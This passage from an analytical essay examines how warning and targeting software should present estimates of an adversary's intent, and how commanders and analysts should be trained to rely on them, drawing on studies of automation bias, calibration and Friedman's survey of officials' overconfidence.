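A soldier's combat identification device sends a radio query to a distant figure, and a friend's transponder answers. If nothing answers, the device reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated device of this kind at more than one level of reliability, and told half of them the level. The study measured response bias, which is how readily a person answers "hostile" whatever their skill at telling targets apart. This bias should rise when "unknown" is a good sign of an enemy and fall when it isn't. People who were told the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to learn it from experience.

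The position of the reliability figure also matters. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) found that people relied on an automated combat identification aid more appropriately when the display built the aid's reliability into the identification itself than when it showed the two separately. An average printed in the corner of a screen or in a manual is therefore a poor substitute for a figure attached to each judgement.

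Averages also don't show whether the system is much better on some cases than on others. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half of them knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence in the present case, continually updated. Over 28 approaches to landing, the second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working.

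Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing people a model's confidence made them trust it more appropriately but did not make the decisions they made with its help more accurate. Knowing when to doubt a model doesn't give people a better answer if they know nothing it doesn't. Intelligence analysts usually do know something extra, such as State B's radio procedure, so they stand to gain more from seeing the model's confidence than those participants did.

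All four experiments gave people a reliability figure that somebody had measured or set. A system that estimates intent usually has no such figure, and a designer should not invent one. The screen can instead show the system's record on questions with checkable answers, along with the number of cases. A made-up example is "of 140 events this system put at about 10%, 17 happened; none was an attack". The last clause is there so the commander can see that the record doesn't cover attacks.

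### Who answers first

An analyst who sees the machine's estimate before forming a view may anchor on it. One remedy is to hide the estimate until the analyst has entered their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it, and they found it less useful. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

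Changing the order of the screen seems to replace one error with another. People who answer after seeing the machine's assessment rely on it too much, and people who answer first defend what they have written. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported a better result in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to make it healthier. Designs that made them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Commanders who choose their own software might well ask the supplier to remove these steps.

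Apart from anchoring, another reason to let people judge intent first is that their independent estimates may contain information the software lacks. An estimate loses that value once its writer has seen the machine's figure. The captain of the USS Sides never shared his correct reading of Iran Air 655. If each ship had recorded its reading before seeing the others', his would have been on the screen.

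A sensible compromise is to vary the procedure by user. Analysts, who have hours, record a probability for every explanation before they see the software's figures, and the screen then shows both sets side by side. The commander sees both sets together. An air-defence crew with two minutes should not have to type anything. If the analyst's figures differ widely from the software's, the next step is to find out which item of evidence or which prior accounts for the difference, since moving either set towards the other only hides the disagreement.

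### Evidence for and against

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy funded research into tactical decisions under stress. The research produced, among other things, a prototype display for captains and their tactical officers. The display showed a contact's history, the evidence for and against an assessment of it, and the assumptions the assessment depended on. *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins, 1996) reports a test of the prototype. Eight expert teams worked through simulated peacekeeping missions close to shore, where civilian and military traffic mix, using their existing system either alone or with the prototype.

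With the prototype, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, picked out more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the task of judging intent, and its participants were professionals. But there were only eight teams, and the prototype changed several things at once, so the gain may have come from the plotted history rather than the list of evidence. More defensive action is also a doubtful measure on its own, because a crew too ready to see threats would take more of it too.

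A more recent experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), *Towards the New XAI*, tested the list on its own, using software that gives no recommendation. The user picks a hypothesis, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. People using it made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They relied on the software less when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. The participants were not analysts and nobody was trying to deceive them, but the design is close to the method Heuer recommended.

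The headings "for" and "against" are not enough, because people tend to treat neutral evidence as support for something. Under "evidence for preparation to attack", the brigade's departure and silence would look like two points in favour, although they hardly help distinguish an attack from a dispersal. For each pair of explanations, the screen can show how strongly each item favours one over the other.

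### "Black Box Warfare" and the trouble with explanations

Researchers have begun to test such screens on soldiers. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system, including its interface, and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. Some participants learned that the information came from the decision-support system, and others that it came from human intelligence officers.

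They approved strikes more readily when the information came from officers than when it came from the machine. Shereshevsky, one of the three investigators, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the difference was greatest where the strike would do heavy collateral damage, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment added details of the information behind each recommendation. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) counted three items of source data per strike in the paper's charts. Shereshevsky writes that these details closed the gap between human and machine. The paper's abstract is a little more cautious and describes explanations as reducing the aversion and making people's evaluations more thoughtful.

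Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, some of which bear on warning systems. The participants knew that no bombs would fall. Another reader of Schneier's post points out that the paper cites reports from Gaza of operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Those reports and the experiment can both be accurate, because people filling in a survey don't have a queue of targets waiting.

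The experiment also tested approval of strikes, not judgements of intent. An officer who distrusts a targeting system holds back from a strike, which usually means a missed target, but distrust of a warning system may lead the officer to ignore a true warning, which could mean losing an air base. The officer might also distrust a machine that called the brigade's move a dispersal, and order an alert that frightens State B.

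The third limitation is that the experimenters measured willingness to approve, which does not show whether the advice deserved approval. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the advice is sound. Suppose officers accept 60% of a system's recommendations, and explanations raise this to 80% for good and bad advice alike. If 90 in every 100 recommendations are sound, the officers accept 18 more sound ones and two more unsound ones. If 50 are sound, they accept ten more of each. Nobody knows which case a system for judging intent would resemble.

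Other experiments on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad have had mixed results. In 2021 Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They checked the AI's answer when checking was easy or the reward was high, and otherwise accepted it. Explanations helped when they made a hard maze much easier to check, but people skipped explanations that took as much work as the maze itself.

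Two studies had similar results with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave its sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people could question an AI about its advice on loan applications. They felt they understood the system better, trusted it more, and relied on it too much, even more so when a language model conducted the conversation.

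In all of these, explaining the machine's reasoning mostly makes it more persuasive, while pointing users to something they can check helps protect them from its errors. That fits "Black Box Warfare", where the added details were source data, although the experiment could not show whether anyone used them to catch an error. A warning screen should therefore show "no transmissions received since midnight, receiver 4" with a link to the log, rather than a fluent paragraph on why the brigade has gone quiet. When two items contradict each other, the screen should show the contradiction, even though a tidier summary would look more professional.

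### The age and source of the data

The US strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the campaign against Iran, killed about 120 children. O'Connor reports that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though none of this is an official finding. An independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure in July to publish the findings. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the inquiry had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering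 the standard intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). That may be true, because if the information about the building was old, the software could have processed it exactly as designed. O'Connor's former officials say that the systems in Iran largely did what their programmers intended. The public does not know what the officers saw on their screens that day, or whether it included a date.

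The reported error was in identifying a target building. A recent photograph might have settled the question, and someone who could see that the information was old would have known to ask for one. But nobody can check a thousand files by eye in a day, which allows about a minute and a half for each. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September. At that pace, a date in small print would not have been enough. The software has to compare the age of each item with how fast what it describes tends to change, and flag items that are past their limit.

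The system should also lower the displayed probability as a label ages. Suppose an analyst's label for a building is 99% likely to be right on the day it goes into the file, and 2% of such buildings change use each year. After ten years the label is only about 81% likely to be right (0.99 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.81), so the system should no longer display 99%.

Evidence about intent goes stale quickly. Vehicles can return to a garrison an hour after a satellite has passed, and a government can change its mind overnight. Assumptions also become outdated, but they are seldom dated. If an Israeli screen in 1973 had shown the assumption known as the Concept with the date of the last report supporting it, an officer might have asked whether it still held.

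Overlooking the date of a receiver's last test can make State B's silence seem much stronger evidence than it is. "No transmissions received" is evidence about the brigade only if the receiver works. Suppose the receiver last passed a self-test 30 hours ago, and State A's engineers think there is a 20% chance that it has failed since. A failed receiver picks up nothing whatever the brigade is doing, so the chance of receiving no transmissions rises from 0.1 to 0.28 if the brigade is on exercise, from 0.5 to 0.6 if it is dispersing, and from 0.8 to 0.84 if it is preparing to attack.

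| | Receiver known to work | 20% chance that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation to attack | 10% | 6% |
| Defensive dispersal | 51% | 34% |
| Exercise | 38% | 60% |

The most likely explanation changes from a dispersal to an exercise, even though nothing about State B has changed. An engineer could remove the doubt in ten minutes by testing the receiver, but only if somebody notices that the last test is 30 hours old.

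The screen should show each item's source beside its age and group reports that come from the same satellite image. It should label items from a channel that State B controls, such as its radio traffic, with plain words like "State B could fake this".

### A screen for State B's brigade

The top of the screen shows the line a commander needs if there is time to read only one: "Preparation to attack: very unlikely (about 10%, range 1–37%). Defensive dispersal is more likely." It includes the rival explanation so that nobody orders an alert without knowing that State B may be acting out of fear.

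Beneath it, the screen shows the three main explanations in their fixed order and how tonight's satellite pass over the warhead store could change the probability of each. The figures are calculated from the invented probabilities used so far. There is about a 30% chance that the satellite will detect warheads leaving.

| | Now | If warheads are leaving | If none are leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation to attack | 10% | 28% | 3% |
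| Defensive dispersal | 51% | 70% | 44% |
| Exercise | 38% | 3% | 53% |

Officers who have waited all night for news of the warheads may mistake a sighting for proof of an attack, when a dispersal would still be more than twice as likely. The middle column shows them this before the image arrives, while they are calm. A line under the table gives the figures' assumption that one of these three explanations is true, and links to the other four.

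Next comes the evidence, one row for each original observation.

| Observation | Source and age | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sheds empty | Satellite image, 14 hours old | Attack or dispersal from exercise, weakly |
| No transmissions received | Receiver 4, last tested 30 hours ago: **test now** | Attack or dispersal from exercise; State B could fake this |
| No warheads seen leaving | Satellite image, 22 hours old, before the silence began | Out of date |
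| No change in State A's own alert | Operations log, 1 hour old | Gives State B no new reason to disperse |

Only the bold words on the page appear in a warning colour, because testing the receiver is the only immediate way to improve the estimate. The last row is there because nobody on the staff would otherwise think to look at their own side. The brigade's symbol on the map stays the same red as every other State B unit, and a small bar beside it shows the three probabilities.

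The screen shows the software's estimates next to the analysts' own, which they entered before the software's appeared. One analyst has put preparation to attack at 30%. Clicking on that estimate shows that the analyst agrees with all of the software's likelihoods and differs only on how often State B uses an exercise as cover. The software's record appears below the estimates, with the number of past forecasts and a note that none concerned an attack.

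After the satellite passes, the column for the observed result replaces "Now", and the old figures stay beneath it with the time at which they applied. If cloud hides the store, the screen shows "no image" and the estimate stays at 10% rather than falling to 3%, because the satellite has not shown that the warheads are still there.

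## Training commanders and analysts to use the estimates

If two officers read "about 10%" on the same screen, one may order an alert because the line contains the word "attack", while the other does nothing because no attack followed the last three warnings. Good wording and layout reduce this difference, but the response also depends on what each officer has learned about the machine and about their own judgement. Researchers know more about how people respond to machine advice than about how to train them to respond better. The main military experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice tested aircraft recognition.

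### Knowledge of AI and willingness to defer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft by its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change their own. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested.

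People with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by quizzing people about AI and asking how much they had heard of it and what experience they had with programming and AI products. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The rate peaked at a score that was low on the scale but close to the average, so the people most likely to defer to the AI had about average knowledge of it.

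The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not whether they were right to. A rate of 16% is better than 25% only if the people at the top of the scale were choosing better, and some evidence suggests they were. Among people who had done badly in practice, switches on the AI's advice were right about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. But Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so their results can't show that lessons would produce the same improvement. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

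### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
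| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made no significant difference to the cadets. That is close to what a trainer would want, because a system's test record is a better reason to rely on it than the fact that it is a computer. Cadets should therefore treat any current estimate of intent as coming from an adviser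 that is still being tested.

The researchers conclude that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does, but their counts cast doubt on this. They say they analyzed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds and got AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 520 rounds in total. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover almost every round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, which may explain much of the 44.4%. The comparison on wrong advice is sounder, because participants had to change their answer to follow it.

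It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage comes from military education, because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, 72% of them were men compared with 43% of the public sample, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The public sample scored barely better than chance during practice, so they had less reason to stand by their answers. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for practice scores and AI background. But neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice, so there is little support for the idea that lessons about AI made the difference.

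The experiment could not test how people respond when the system gives no alarm. People who rely too much on a warning system may do nothing because no alarm has sounded, and so miss a threat. Judging intent also differs from the participants' task of identifying aircraft, because no guide contains the right answer and a trainer cannot score the judgement at once.

### Expertise and rejected advice

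Inexperienced people seem more likely to follow bad advice, while skilled people seem more likely to reject good advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors rejected correct AI suggestions more often than online crowd workers did under three of the four forms of advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered quiz questions with AI help, a strong team relied on the AI too little, a weak team relied on it too much, and middling teams struck the best balance. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their initial answer was right.

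The quiz teams also failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Any staff with several AI tools could make the same error. An analyst who already believes State B's brigade is on exercise could ask two assistants, find one that agrees and ignore the other.

Experts can reject good AI advice partly because they are too sure of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence rejected AI recommendations they should have accepted. In another study it cites, people with a more accurate sense of their own ability used AI advice more sensibly. Showing analysts how often their own estimates turn out right may therefore do more good than teaching them about the software.

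The little evidence on senior officers concerns their stated trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army used in an imagined war and rated how far they trusted it. Details such as the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest.

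These are sensible distinctions, but they would not protect the officers from a poor estimate of intent. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, although a bad assessment can lead to a strike. They also gave weight to precision, but nobody can give an honest precision figure for intent. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." This is prudent if the officer means to keep checking the AI's advice, but it is algorithm aversion if the officer would reject that advice whatever its record. The survey didn't give the officers any advice to accept or reject, so it can't show which is the case.

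### The Patriot batteries in 2003

An armed force also teaches its people how much to rely on a system through standing orders and drills. The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis ships both defend against aircraft and missiles, and both have modes in which the system identifies a threat and fires unless somebody stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services ran these systems.

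Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. This made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time to decide. The system had been regarded as a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics later said that its crews trained through rote drills, with little practice in judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats and fired, killing three people. In a third incident, a pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

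In some of these incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement. The crew had the authority to refuse, but had learned to react quickly and trust the system. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and mechanical failures, including operating procedures that did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

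The Navy taught its crews to be more sceptical. Several sailors work on identifying each contact, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that queries aircraft may be faulty. But the same manual tells a crew that is short of time and has received no correct reply to assume that the contact is an enemy. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship had labelled hostile by default. A crew that doubts its equipment can still make the same error by following this instruction.

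Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as the opposite of the Patriot case, because Aegis had the right data and the crew did not accept them. But the captain and his air warfare officer acted on what colleagues told them the consoles showed, so the crew may not have distrusted the machine. A drill that makes each person read the altitude from their own console before speaking would address that error better than a lecture on trusting Aegis.

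A comparison of two services and a few accidents can't prove that doctrine caused the difference, since the crews also faced different threats, but it still helps in designing training for warning staff. The Army set a default for missiles that arrive in minutes, and that default also shaped how crews treated aircraft. A headquarters might similarly have good reason to train its staff to accept the software's position reports without question, then find that they accept its estimates of intent the same way.

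It is sometimes right to train people to leave a machine alone. The US Navy, for example, instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer holds the correct angle more reliably than they can (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). The Navy can give that order because it has seen a great many launches, whereas no headquarters has watched a warning system through even twenty comparable crises.

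### Overconfidence among officials

To decide when to overrule a machine, people need a fair idea of how good their own judgement is, and most security officials seem to lack it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 estimates made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

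When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, were also overconfident, but much less so. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials.

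The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Somebody who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse. The statements they thought more likely did tend to be true more often, but they were so overconfident that the penalties for confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of what they knew. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by making every estimate less certain.

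The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. Friedman wrote 280 pairs of opposite questions and gave each official one of the two at random. Some, for example, estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to about 100%. On average they added up to 110%, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 pairs.

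This bias matters for warning because the usual question is whether an attack is coming. State A's instructors could demonstrate it to a class in five minutes. They would give everyone the file on the brigade, ask half the class for the chance that State B is preparing to attack, and ask the other half for the chance that it is doing something else. If the two averages add up to 115%, the extra 15 points came from the wording of the question. Analysts who have seen this in their own answers may be more willing to spread 100% across the full list of explanations, as Friedman recommends.

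### A two-minute briefing

Before they started, Friedman gave 689 of the officials, chosen at random, a text that took about two minutes to read. It showed how overconfident earlier classes had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. These officials had a better average Brier score than the 643 who did not get the text, 0.274 against 0.291. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance and equals a quarter of the usual spread between officials. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Estimates by officials who got the text averaged 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the others.

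That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They also answered the questions right after reading the text. Nobody has tested whether the gain lasts a week, or whether it would hold up during a night shift in a crisis. If the text works only as a reminder, a headquarters could show it whenever an analyst opens the form for entering probabilities, which would take almost no effort.

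The main danger is that analysts will apply the lesson in the wrong place. Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits his survey, in which nearly a third of the statements that officials thought 10% likely were true, but it would be bad advice for estimating the chance of a surprise attack. If an analyst in State A moved the 10% estimate for preparation to attack halfway to 50%, it would triple to 30%, and the same correction would cause serious alarm in every quiet week.

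The analyst should correct the inputs instead. The 10% depends on judgements such as the 0.8 chance that a brigade preparing to attack would go silent, and overconfident people make such judgements too extreme. If the analyst moves each of these likelihoods halfway to 50%, the estimated probability of attack falls to 3%, closer to its starting value of 1%. The first correction raised the estimate, but this one lowers it because weaker evidence should leave an estimate closer to the base rate, which for an attack is far below 50%. Instructors who teach officials to be less certain therefore need to teach base rates in the same lesson. Otherwise the training will reduce overconfidence but produce more false alarms.

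### Feedback on one's own estimates

A general warning against overconfidence can also be wrong for the person receiving it. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts on the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts made those forecasts in their real work, where colleagues read drafts and a bad call has consequences, while Friedman's came from quick surveys. An instructor who told analysts like these to be more cautious would make their forecasts worse.

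Individual feedback avoids this problem. In calibration training, people make a set of estimates, see how often they were right at each level of probability, and try again. Overconfident people learn to move their estimates towards the base rate, and underconfident people learn to move theirs away from it. Friedman could not do this because each class was available only once, but cites two related successes. Intelligence analysts who watched six instructional videos made more accurate judgements, as did forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who took an hour of online training.

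A short test can detect a problem as large as the one Friedman found. Suppose an officer gives ten statements a 90% chance of being true and only six are. A well-calibrated officer would do that badly only about once in 80 such tests. Detecting smaller errors takes more questions, and so does detecting errors near the ends of the scale, where most warning estimates lie. It takes hundreds of cases to tell whether an analyst's 2% estimates should have been 4%.

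Feedback that corrects people's opinion of themselves should also make them less likely to reject good advice, but it could lead some of them to accept the software's advice too readily. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and went on relying on it. An analyst who has just scored poorly may likewise start copying the software. The obvious precaution is to have the software answer the same questions and to show both sets of results together. The analyst might then learn, for example, that the software is better than they are at predicting when trucks will leave a depot but worse at predicting what State B will do after a change of commander.

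### Practice with a system that fails

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainers can use this finding by letting commanders and analysts see the system fail before they need it.

An undergraduate thesis tested 113 people in a simulation much like the alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. In each of five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, participants had 25 warning indicators and under two minutes to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but an AI system put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Among participants for whom the AI had been right four times in a row, 31% launched a strike,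 compared with 9% of those who had no AI and 9% of those who had seen it make one obvious mistake earlier.

The result is striking but rests on very few people, about eleven who launched in the first group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the thesis didn't include a group that received the same advice from a person, so participants might have followed any confident adviser. The experiment ended with a false alarm, so participants who had learned to ignore the AI were right to do so, but the thesis didn't test whether they would also have ignored a true warning.

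*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured people's trust in an AI assistant as they worked with it. People followed more of its wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more of its correct advice when their trust was low, and the second link was stronger. If a staged AI failure in training lowers trust across the board, commanders and analysts will act on fewer false alarms but miss more real warnings.

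Trainers should teach people to recognise particular faults. A receiver that picks up no radio traffic might be broken, a satellite image might be two days old, or two reports might come from one source. An attentive analyst can find signs of each fault. Half of the drills should contain no fault, so that a trainee who always overrules the software does as badly as one who never does. In some drills, the fault should make the software miss an attack. For example, State B might fake ordinary radio traffic while its launchers leave.

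Trainees also need to learn that if the software estimates a 10% chance that an adversary is preparing to attack and nothing happens, this is not a false alarm, because nine out of ten such cases should end peacefully. An officer who has seen nine quiet nights may still conclude that the system is useless and ignore it when an attack is coming.

Staff need to repeat some of this practice whenever the software changes. Boeing added a stabilising program to its 737 Max airliner without explaining it properly to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the pilots did not respond to the program's errors as Boeing had assumed. Similarly, a new language model or a revised table of likelihoods could invalidate what warning staff have learned about a system, even if the screen looks the same.

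Analysts should also work some cases without the software. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, which led to concern that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. Analysts who have spent years editing the software's estimates may similarly struggle to make their own when it returns "no estimate".

### Taking the adversary's perspective

Calibration and failure drills teach trainees to handle numbers better, but they do not help an analyst who has never considered that State B might be afraid. Perspective-taking exercises are meant to make analysts consider such possibilities. Trainees play State B's staff, receive only the information State B would have, and explain State A's recent conduct from that position. They may find that an alert State A ordered as a precaution looks like preparation for an attack.

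Perspective-taking exercises may not prevent the conflicts described by the spiral model, in which each side mistakes the other's fear for aggression. *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. People in both countries showed the kind of thinking that drives a spiral. Prompting them to take the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their own identity or goals. One possible reason is that imagining a rival's ambitions in detail may make people more alarmed. The experiments measured public attitudes, so the results may not hold for trained analysts, but they are a reason not to assume the exercise is harmless.

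Arguing State B's case in an exercise could also lead analysts to miss warnings by making its innocent explanations too easy to believe. In 1973, Israeli analysts considered how Israel looked to Syria and wrongly concluded that Syria was moving troops out of fear.

State A can reduce both risks by requiring trainees to express what they learn as a change to an input. Suppose they realise that State A's own alert last week gave State B a reason to worry. They double the prior for defensive dispersal from 9% to 18% and lower the prior for an exercise by the same amount. The probability of dispersal rises from 51% to 70%, and that of preparation to attack falls from 10% to 7%. But a frightened government may also be more likely to strike first. If the trainees also double the prior for attack, from 1% to 2%, the probability of attack rises to 13%. Considering how State A's actions look to State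 B can therefore raise or lower the estimated probability of attack. In both cases defensive dispersal is the most likely explanation, and another State A alert would increase the fear behind it.

### An exercise for State A's staff

Military exercises would undo much of this training, because planners want their staff to practise fighting and so usually have the imaginary enemy attack. If half of a trainee's practice cases end in war, the trainee may come to expect the same of half of all suspicious movements. With a prior of 50% instead of 1%, the brigade's departure and silence would give a 92% probability of attack.

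A realistic mixture is impractical because trainees would sit through about a hundred peaceful cases for each attack. Instructors can instead have them judge the evidence separately from the base rate. For each new report, the trainee states how much more likely that report would be if State B were preparing to attack than if it were dispersing or on exercise. These answers don't depend on how many attacks the planners wrote into the course. The instructor then supplies a base rate from State B's real record, and the trainee combines it with those answers.

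Twenty short cases would be enough for a first trial of the course. Ten would contain a fault in the software's evidence and ten would not, and each group would include both attacks and innocent movements. Instructors would count separately how often a trainee followed a faulty estimate and how often they overruled a sound one, because a trainee who exchanged one error for the other could get the same overall accuracy score. A randomly chosen half of the class would take the course before doing the cases, and the rest would do the same cases before taking it. Both groups would do a second set of cases six months later, before the second group took the course, to show whether the effect lasts.

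## Moving from an estimate to a decision in a crisis

A commander who reads "about 10%" exactly as the analysts meant it still has to decide what to do. At 10%, firing on State B's missile brigade would be reckless, while moving State A's own aircraft out of range might be sensible, because a mistaken strike would do far more harm than an unnecessary move.

### The threshold for acting

Two costs determine how probable an attack has to be before an action is worth taking. F is the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off State A is for having acted when no attack was coming. M is the cost of failing to act, meaning how much worse off it is for having done nothing when an attack was coming. If p is the probability of attack, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p is above

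p* = F ÷ (F + M)

The costs below are invented, on a scale where only their relative size matters.

| Action | F | M | Threshold | Average cost of acting at 10% | Average cost of not acting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive strike on the brigade | 60 | 40 | 60% | 54 | 4 |
| Dispersing State A's aircraft to other airfields | 2 | 38 | 5% | 1.8 | 3.8 |

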